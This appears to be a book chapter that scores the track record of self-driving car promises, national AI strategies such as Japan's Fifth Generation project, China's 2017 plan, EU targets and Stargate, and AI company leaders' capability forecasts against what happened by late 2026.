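To support his promise, Ghosn cited his 2007 pledge to mass-market a zero-emission car by 2010, which Nissan met with the electric Leaf (Nissan, 2013). But carmakers already knew how to build an electric car in 2007, whereas nobody in 2013 knew how to build a car that could drive itself through a town. Nissan also never specified how much the driver would still have to do, which made it easier for the company to settle for driver assistance.

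Ford made a more exact promise. Its press release, reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), promised a "level 4" car, which drives itself without human help within a limited area or set of conditions. Ford also set targets for its own activity, such as doubling its Silicon Valley staff and investing in a maker of laser sensors, but these were weak evidence that the car would exist in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system, in October 2022.

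GM's promise to launch in 2019 was conditional. According to Associated Press, the company expected to meet that date "based on its current rate of change", and SupplyChainBrain quotes GM's president, Dan Ammann, saying it would be ready "if we continue on the current rate of change". A year later, a person with direct knowledge of the technology at Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, told The Information that wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. That forecast of about 2028 looks far more accurate today than the one GM gave investors.

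Cruise (2022) told California regulators that it had completed the state's first public driverless paid ride in June 2022 and more than 10,000 driverless rides by December. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that a Cruise car later dragged a person whom a human driver had just hit, and that GM suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded it a year later.

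Musk's cross-country drive was a "goal" he felt "pretty good" about, Inverse reported. He made a firmer promise of a million robotaxis, most of them customers' cars. Bloomberg News' *Musk* (2019) explains that owners would add their own Teslas to a shared network once the cars could drive themselves. Tesla could count on having the cars, so the promise depended almost entirely on software that did not exist.

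### Why a demonstration says little about deployment

Even if Musk's drive from Los Angeles to New York had gone perfectly in 2017, the prospects for his robotaxis would have been almost unchanged. A car that gets into trouble it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles, on average, would still have about a 76% chance of driving those 2,800 miles without help. But a million such cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would get into trouble five million times a year, or nearly 14,000 times a day.

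A company demonstrating a self-driving car picks the route and the weather and can try again if the first attempt goes badly, while a taxi service has to handle whatever trips and conditions come up.

Early progress misleads engineers for a related reason. A fault that appears every thousand miles shows up within days in a small test fleet, and engineers can fix it. But by December 2022, Cruise had driven just over 600,000 miles without a driver, so there was about a 94% chance that it had never encountered a fault that appears every ten million miles. Cars improve quickly while engineers are fixing common faults, and Ammann was projecting that pace onto the rare ones.

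Some problems appear only when there are many cars, so a demonstration with one car cannot reveal them. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is safe. This had worked in smaller outages. This time the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and the requests piled up. Brooks describes intersections blocked by stationary Waymos.

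### How many miles show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars kill no more people than human drivers do. At the time, Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven.

The calculation starts from a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver. If it drives *n* miles and its death rate per mile is *r*, its chance of getting through without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a car with no deaths is at least as safe as a human, a tester needs enough miles to push that chance down to 5%:

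e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3.0

n ≈ 3.0 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before companies released them. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover enough miles. In 2016, Ford was planning a test fleet of about 30 cars.

This made the public dates harder to meet than they looked. Even if GM's or Ford's cars had been as safe as human drivers, neither company could have proved it from road miles by 2019 or 2021. They would have had to start small with unproven cars and slowly persuade regulators to let them expand as evidence came in. Musk's schedule also left little time for this. According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he expected Tesla to be satisfied with its cars by the second quarter of 2020 and regulators somewhere to approve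 them within the year.

Waymo took a slow approach, and passed one million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By the end of June 2026, its five longest-running areas had reached about 271 million miles, and at that spring's pace they would have passed 275 million in July. The total was above 300 million by late October, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026).

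The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, so passing it does not settle the question of deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's safety table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show which requirement applies.

Serious crashes are more common than deaths, so they give a clearer answer. For the miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three actual crashes against 58 expected. Luck cannot explain a gap that large. Even allowing for chance at the 95% level, Waymo's figure is about 86% below the human one. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

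Waymo produces these figures itself, although eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The evidence also comes mostly from city streets. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

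### A skeptic's dated predictions

Brooks, who has built robots for decades, published dated predictions about self-driving cars on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. He usually gave the earliest year something could happen.

| Prediction for US cities | No earlier than | What happened | Was he right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020, and Cruise in San Francisco in 2022 | Yes, narrowly |
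| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Yes |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 | Almost certainly |
| Driverless taxis with any pick-up and drop-off point, even in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | No |

A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2025" is correct whether it happens in 2026 or never. Brooks's correct predictions therefore show that the companies were too optimistic, but they are little evidence of how well he could predict when self-driving cars would arrive. He was himself too optimistic about electric cars, which he thought might reach 30% of US sales by 2027. They made up less than 9% in 2025.

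Brooks's biggest error was his 2032 prediction. He concedes that Waymo has something that "looks and feels like" the service he described, but he does not mark himself wrong. He argues that the cars are not truly driverless because remote workers help them when they get stuck. That help does affect the business, since a robotaxi saves money mainly by needing fewer drivers. But his 2018 wording did not rule out remote help, and when he scored his 50-city prediction in summer 2026, he agreed to count services that use it. By that standard, the service he predicted for 2032 arrived eight years early.

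Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and he reports that none had come true, even late. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic would rule out a success rate above 15% if the 18 cases were independent, but they were not, because the companies were competing with each other and reading the same research. A skeptic also chose the predictions. Still, zero out of 18 is a much worse record than any large sample of weapons, software or crowdfunded products has.

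Skeptics were sometimes too quick to judge as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) described them as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. But Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, according to eWeek, to more than 400,000 by February 2026.

### What early dates earned and what missing them cost

When GM announced its 2019 launch to investors, Ammann told them that one self-driving car could eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary vehicle, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020* reports that Wall Street was worried about demand for Teslas in April 2019, when Musk said robotaxis would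 make the company "extremely cashflow-positive". Ford paired its 2021 date with a plan to double a Palo Alto team of more than 130 researchers. A bold project probably helped to recruit the new researchers, though it is hard to separate the effect of the date from that of the salaries.

Companies lost much less by missing a date than by failing to build the car. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it gave up, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo. Waymo was three years late by Brin's count, but investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026. Tesla's share price rose several-fold in 2020, even though the million robotaxis did not appear that year. The $140 billion fall described in the first chapter came six years later. Delays to specific products usually hurt a company's shares, but missing this date does not seem to have made Tesla's shareholders give up on robotaxis.

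### Who delivered

Waymo operated in 15 US cities in late October 2026 and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The number of cities slightly overstates its reach, because some of its fleets are small. Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver (reported in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*).

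Waymo's service is probably still far from profitable. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Ridership growth has also slowed. When Waymo reached 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, eWeek calculated that it could reach a million by early 2026 if the trend held, but it reached less than half that.

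Tesla's service is much smaller. It began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat of each. That October, Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double the fleet. He had also wanted to open in six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla opened in none. In summer 2026 Brooks, a persistent critic of Musk, wrote that every Tesla robotaxi still had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without drivers, but only in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

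Waymo missed its early dates, as its rivals did. Besides Brin's forecast, it said in late 2017 that a commercial driverless service in the Phoenix area was a few months away, but the public waited almost three years for it. Its recent promises have been to bring a service that already worked to more cities. It promised Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened both. It promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026, and all five were running by September, when *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa had opened too.

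In February 2026 Waymo set a larger target. With $16 billion in new funding, it planned to expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By late October it had added ten since the start of the year, so it would have to open at least as many again in two months to meet the target.

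## Do national AI strategies deliver what they announce?

Waymo could promise new cities with some confidence because it already had a working service and decided for itself where to expand. A government with a national AI strategy controls much less. It can pay for research, buildings and computers, but whether the country leads in AI depends largely on companies. Most strategies include promises of both spending and AI leadership.

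### Japan built its machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer. Its designers expected future machines to store large amounts of knowledge and draw logical conclusions from it. Programmers would write facts and rules, and many processors working in parallel would find the answers. The project's statement of goals, *Aim of the Project*, called for a prototype by the end of the ten years.

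Japan's government and computer manufacturers set up a joint institute, ICOT, which built a series of these "inference machines" and the software to run them. The ten years ended in March 1992, and ICOT took one more year to finish and evaluate the work. The project received ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist, reviewed the results in June 1992. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) credited the project with showing that logic could serve as one efficient framework for designing both hardware and software, and with enormous gains from parallel processing.

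Few customers wanted the machines. General-purpose computers had become so fast and cheap that specialized ones had little advantage, and companies had lost interest in AI built from hand-written rules. The New York Times headlined its June 1992 article "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", according to Watkins, who reproduces part of it. In the article, Japanese executives argued that such programs could be valuable even if no useful product emerged. The project had trained hundreds of engineers in advanced computer science, and perhaps thousands. Its staff numbered only about 100, so the higher figure presumably includes people who rotated through the project or worked on it at member companies.

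Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, go further and argue that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world, and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. This could easily be an excuse invented afterwards, but there is some early evidence for it. Shapiro (1992) quotes his own summary of the goals from ten years earlier, which included original research and raising Japan's prestige. The same summary gives the "ultimate goal" as integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". The applications of the 1990s ran on other machines, so the defense covers only part of what the project set out to do.

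### China's three dates

In July 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, calls it an "important aspirational document" in *Full Translation* (2017). The plan has a goal for each of three dates:

| Date | Position in the world | Size of the core AI industry |
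|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the leading countries | 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and world-leading in some fields | 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary center of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan |

The 2020 and 2025 sums are in ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*, and the 2030 sum is in OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, which adds a target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries. These are targets for industry size rather than budgets, so the government could meet them without spending any particular amount.

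The 2025 industry target looks easily met. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimated the core industry at about 578 billion yuan in 2023. However, the institute is part of the government that set the target, and "core AI industry" has no fixed boundary. Companies also have reason to label more of their work as AI when the government favors the industry. Still, the target required growth of about 22% a year from 2020, which is not much for a field growing as fast as AI.

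The other 2025 goals are much harder to judge. No one has defined what counts as a major breakthrough in basic theory, or said who decides. The goal of being "world-leading in some fields" is so loose that it's very hard to fail. If China had a 20% chance of leading in each of ten fields, and the chances were independent, it would have an 89% chance of leading in at least one. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were releasing some of the world's best openly available models in 2025, so officials can reasonably claim success, but they could probably have claimed it with a weaker record too.

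Chinese officials tend to defend the country's progress with counts, such as the size of the industry and its share of AI patents. Patent counts measure how much companies and universities file, which depends partly on what the government rewards. The industry ministry made more testable promises in December 2017, in its action plan for 2018–2020. Triolo and Kania, in *Translation*, describe the plan as having some concrete metrics for progress. A government will find it harder to be that specific about thirteen years than about three.

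### Europe met its target and fell further behind

The European Commission adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI in December 2018. Its overall goal was to make the EU the world's leading region for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure" AI. The only numerical targets were for combined public and private investment, which was to reach €20 billion over 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year over the following decade.

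The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that EU AI investment exceeded the 2018–2020 target. Over the same years, the gap between American and European AI investment more than doubled.

This was predictable in 2018. The target of €20 billion over three years is about €6.7 billion a year. An outside study had already estimated 2016 AI investment at €12.1–18.6 billion in North America and €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe. Europe could therefore meet its target and still invest only around half of what North America had invested in 2016, or less. The auditors found no documented assessment behind the €20 billion target.

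Nobody can say whether Europe is meeting its target of €20 billion a year in AI investment, although an investment target should be among the easiest promises to check. The Commission never specified how to measure the target, and the EU observatory that estimated AI investment had a mandate to produce data only for 2019–2021. At the time of the audit, the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023.

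The Commission also wanted every member state to publish its own AI strategy by June 2019. Ten of the 28 members had one by then, and five of those had published theirs before the EU plan existed. By mid-2023, 23 of the 27 remaining members had a strategy. As with NASA's projects, most strategies arrived eventually, but many were late.

The auditors and the Commission disagree about whether the EU met its AI spending target. The Commission had promised to put €1 billion a year into AI research and innovation from 2021. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the auditors calculated that the EU underspent by €600 million because its main research program started late. The European Commission (2024) replied that it had mobilized more than €3 billion in 2021–2022, well over the plan. The Commission counted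 money in its calls for proposals, including money from a second program, so the two may partly disagree about what counts as spending.

In its wider defense, the Commission wrote that the 2018 plan had succeeded in getting 23 countries to adopt strategies, "even if for some Member States with delay". It also pointed to the AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law anywhere, and argued that an AI industry takes time to grow. The law is a fair point, because the EU can write rules by itself. The strategies are weaker evidence, because the auditors found that the Commission could not tell how much money each country would contribute under them.

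Europe has since added an outcome target that anyone can check. It wants 75% of firms to use AI by 2030, up from 8% in 2021, which requires an average rise of more than seven percentage points a year. Meeting the target would not show that Europe leads in AI, because the firms could be using American products. In a June 2026 report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission expects European businesses to keep relying on American AI providers.

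### Seven gigafactories, none built

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", computing centers large enough to train the most advanced models. The Commission later raised the number to seven after strong interest from companies, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. On November 13, 2026, von der Leyen described the plan to EU leaders in Dublin as seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

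Of the €30 billion, the Commission expects €20 billion from private investors and €10 billion from the EU and its member states. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at only about €1 billion. Member states are expected to match it, which would bring the public money to about €2 billion, or 7% of the €30 billion. The rest of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget, which governments have not agreed. The public money will come as a guarantee to buy computing time, so the companies have to raise most of the construction money themselves.

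The sites are smaller than some headlines suggest. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported at least 100,000 advanced chips for each site, but Open Future, citing the tender documents, lists three sites of that size and four with at least 75,000.

The deadline for bids has moved repeatedly:

- The Commission opened the call on July 30, 2026, with bids due by November 12.
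- In October it moved the date to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).
- On November 5 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, moved the date for one of the tender's two lots to February 4, 2027. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments.
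- By November 30 the Commission had announced another extension, to December 30, which El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports. This apparently applies to the other lot.

Receiving no bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of failure, because bidders for large contracts usually submit late. The missing government money is more worrying. Expressing interest in 2025 cost companies almost nothing, but a bid commits them to a multibillion-euro project, and they have to guess how much of the public contribution will arrive.

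As of December 2026, the EU has not chosen a builder for any gigafactory, and construction will not start before 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for operation. One site might make that date, especially if a company extends a campus it already has, but it is very unlikely that all seven will.

The Commission already has a smaller network of 19 AI centers attached to public supercomputers, one of which, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world. In *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects another machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, in 2027. Meanwhile, the ambitions have grown. On November 30, the day El Derecho reported the latest extension, the Commission received a blueprint for closing the AI gap with the United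 States and China, which NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) describes as a €500 billion push.

### Stargate

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle beside him. The plan was the companies' own, and the money was to be private. The companies said a new venture "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI data centers for OpenAI in the United States, with $100 billion to be deployed immediately. That puts the deadline in January 2029.

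In September 2025 the plan's sponsors, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, said it was ahead of schedule. They announced five more sites, which they said brought it to nearly seven gigawatts of capacity (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) and more than $400 billion over three years. By then OpenAI was running its first workloads at the original site in Abilene, Texas, where construction continued well into 2026. *OpenAI, SoftBank и Oracle вложат до $500 млрд в ИИ-инфраструктуру США* (Darth Sahara, August 2026) still described the first Texas data centers as under construction and the planned investment as "up to" $500 billion.

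The claim to be ahead of schedule concerns plans and contracts, which can precede the buildings by years, as in OpenAI's more recent deals. In August 2026 it agreed to take up to about eight gigawatts of computing capacity from a complex in Pike County, Ohio, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). In July, in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, OpenAI described a project in Georgia that will receive 3.2 gigawatts of power in phases between 2028 and 2032. If the Georgia power arrives in equal yearly steps, the two projects would have about 1.4 of their 11.2 gigawatts, or 13%, by the end of 2028.

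The Ohio deal also shows how many different things "committed" can mean:

- OpenAI has signed a lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, gives the campus's full size as ten gigawatts.
- The chipmaker Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. A guarantee normally costs the guarantor nothing unless the other party fails to pay.
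- Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, as Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reports. That is about 1.4% of the guarantee.

Stargate's running total depends heavily on whether it includes the ten gigawatts, the $105 billion and the $1.5 billion, or only finished buildings. It is also unclear which projects belong in the total, because the January 2025 announcement described what one new venture would invest, while OpenAI is developing the Georgia site itself and renting the Ohio one. If the sponsors can decide later what counts as Stargate, they can fairly easily announce that they have reached $500 billion.

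By January 2029, Stargate seems most likely to have several large sites running, with much of its announced capacity not yet delivered. It would still be one of the largest private construction efforts in history. Stargate has an activity target that relies on familiar technology. Companies already know how to build data centers, so its prospects depend mainly on financing, electricity and demand for AI.

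### Which promises can an outsider check?

Activity targets are usually easier to check than outcome targets, but these four cases include exceptions of both kinds. China set a numerical target for the size of its AI industry, which is an outcome, while nobody can check whether Europe met its activity target of €20 billion a year.

| Promise | Type | Due | Checkable? | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
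| Japan: build a prototype | Activity | 1992 | Yes | On time, apart from a final year of finishing work |
| Japan: systems for the next decade's main applications | Outcome | 1990s | Yes | Abandoned |
| China: core industry of 400 billion yuan | Outcome | 2025 | Roughly | On time, by a state institute's estimate |
| China: breakthroughs and a lead in some fields | Outcome | 2025 | No | Impossible to check |
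| China: world's primary AI center | Outcome | 2030 | Only if the lead is large | Not yet due |
| EU: €20 billion of investment | Activity | 2020 | Yes | On time |
| EU: €20 billion a year | Activity | 2030 | Not without new data | Impossible to check so far |
| EU: a strategy in every member state | Activity | June 2019 | Yes | Partly delivered |
| EU: 75% of firms using AI | Outcome | 2030 | Yes | Not yet due |
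| EU: seven gigafactories | Activity | Mid-2028 | Yes | Not yet due; none under construction |
| Stargate: $500 billion invested | Activity | January 2029 | Only with an agreed definition | Not yet due; first site in use |

The EU's investment target is only partly an activity target, because the Commission also promised spending by private companies. Governments often include private spending in their headline sums. The €20 billion that private investors are supposed to put into gigafactories is a forecast of those investors' decisions, and it should have a much lower probability of delivery than money a parliament has already approved.

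### Strategies or companies?

The evidence from these four cases mostly suggests that a country's position in AI comes from companies that would have done much the same without a national strategy.

The United States already led in AI before the Stargate announcement. The auditors put US government spending on AI at $3.3 billion in 2022, while Stargate's sponsors alone talked of investing an average of $125 billion a year. The government published AI research plans in 2016, 2019 and 2023, which the auditors found more detailed on research priorities than Europe's. But those plans directed federal agencies, and companies such as Google and Microsoft made their own decisions.

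Like the minister in the first chapter who promised faster internet, China's government was partly promising growth that was already happening when it announced its AI plan in 2017. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), published 12 days after the plan, describes a surge of private investment already under way, with chatbot startups meeting many investors and mid-sized technology companies demonstrating self-driving cars. DeepSeek, the company most responsible for the recent reputation of Chinese models, grew out of a hedge fund.

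Europe is the most useful comparison because its results differ between the parts of AI that governments pay for and the parts they don't. According to the auditors, the EU published more peer-reviewed AI research than anywhere else in 2022, and public money supports most of that work. Yet Europe and Central Asia together filed only 4% of the world's AI patent applications in 2021, compared with about 17% for North America. Private AI investment has been lower in Europe than in the United States and China since 2015, three years before the plan. The French company Mistral built one of the largest AI data centers now running in the EU while the Commission was still preparing to choose builders for its gigafactories.

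Governments still have influence. Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI all rely on university-trained researchers, and China has an enormous supply of electricity for data centers, which matters more as models grow. But state-owned utilities built most of that supply under energy policy, and much of it would exist even if the State Council had never published an AI plan.

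## How accurate are AI companies about what they will build and when?

Companies know how to build the data centers that Stargate promised. They also set dates for what the models trained there will be able to do, which is harder to plan. Some of these statements are announced commitments, such as OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher. Others are predictions about AI in general, but they come from people whose companies would help make them come true, so they can be scored using the same six results.

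| Speaker and date | Statement | Due | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, late 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Musk later gave 2026 or 2027 | Late |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Far ahead in mathematics, behind elsewhere | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | As above | Not yet due |
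| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | True at Anthropic, later than forecast | Late |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced success | On time, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Date unchanged | Not yet due |

### Ninety percent of the code

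In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (Fortune, 2025).

This forecast was wrong if it referred to all code. Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code in January at about 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. By then the magazine was describing the forecast as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, which was milder than the version it had printed ten months earlier.

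Amodei's forecast was more accurate if he meant only Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked that reading seven months after the forecast and concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the 90% figure was not true. By late January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). The forecast seems to have come true at Anthropic seven to ten months after Amodei made it.

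Cherny has an incentive to give a high figure for the share of code written by AI, since he runs the tool that writes it, and even an accurate figure can mislead. If Claude adds 900 lines a day to an engineer's usual 100, the AI share reaches 90% even though the engineer still writes as much as before.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman hedged when he set OpenAI's two goals in October 2025. He called an AI research intern by September 2026 "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him as saying, "We may totally fail at this goal".

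On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the published evidence concerned how heavily researchers were using AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that OpenAI's research staff ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every eight hours of human labor, up from less than one in June. The median researcher who used coding agents consumed more than $600 worth of computing a day. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that the 3.1 figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments,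 so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

Figures that OpenAI released in November are a better test. They estimate how often agents finish research tasks without human help, sorted by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
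|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling task length cut the success rate by about a quarter. If the rate keeps falling in that proportion, agents would finish about 20% of tasks that take a person two to four working days. This is a rough extrapolation from two numbers, but OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of that length.

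A 20% success rate might still satisfy the definition, because "can carry out" sets no minimum rate and "under human direction" allows for help. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

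OpenAI met its date with a useful system, and the improvement between March and October was fast. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the system deserves to be called an intern, because OpenAI chose the definition and took the measurements. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) raised this objection the day after the announcement.

### Smarter than any human

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he changed the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Each time, he predicted it would happen in about a year, much as ITER was always about ten years from starting.

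Anthropic's "powerful AI" is better defined. In advice to the US government in March 2025, the company described it as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, having solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. It probably won't reach it in most other disciplines by early 2027, judging by OpenAI's agents, which finish about a third of day-long research tasks unaided. Anthropic's models are not far enough ahead of OpenAI's to change this conclusion.

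Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress has gone about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". An error of that size would be small in a forecast for 2050, but a two-year delay would double the wait for something forecast in 2025 to arrive in 2027.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

A few famous statements are a poor sample, for the reasons given in the first chapter. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions and had graded five by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The misses included Musk's date and Amodei's 90% figure.

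Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached a very different conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which compared several groups of forecasters. He reviewed 18 months of predictions by AI company leaders, AI researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He also included his own predictions, among them the formal forecasts he had made for a panel called LEAP in August 2025. He checked them all against benchmark scores, company revenue and AI's use at work.

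| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
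| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open math problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Hundreds of important ones solved by October 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

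Todd calls that only a little too optimistic. The errors are small in months because the forecasts were short. But at the slow end of his range, work forecast to take six months took 18, an overrun of 200%. That is proportionally worse than any of the 18 missile programs in Voth and colleagues' list, the worst of which overran by 173%. A 200% overrun on a 20-year fusion forecast would be a delay of 40 years.

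This makes it unclear how to correct a longer forecast. Altman gave himself 29 months to build an automated researcher. If leaders tend to be up to a year late whatever the horizon, the latest date is March 2029. If they tend to take up to three times as long as they say, it's January 2033. Weapons programs with short schedules overran by larger percentages than those with long ones, which suggests a date in between.

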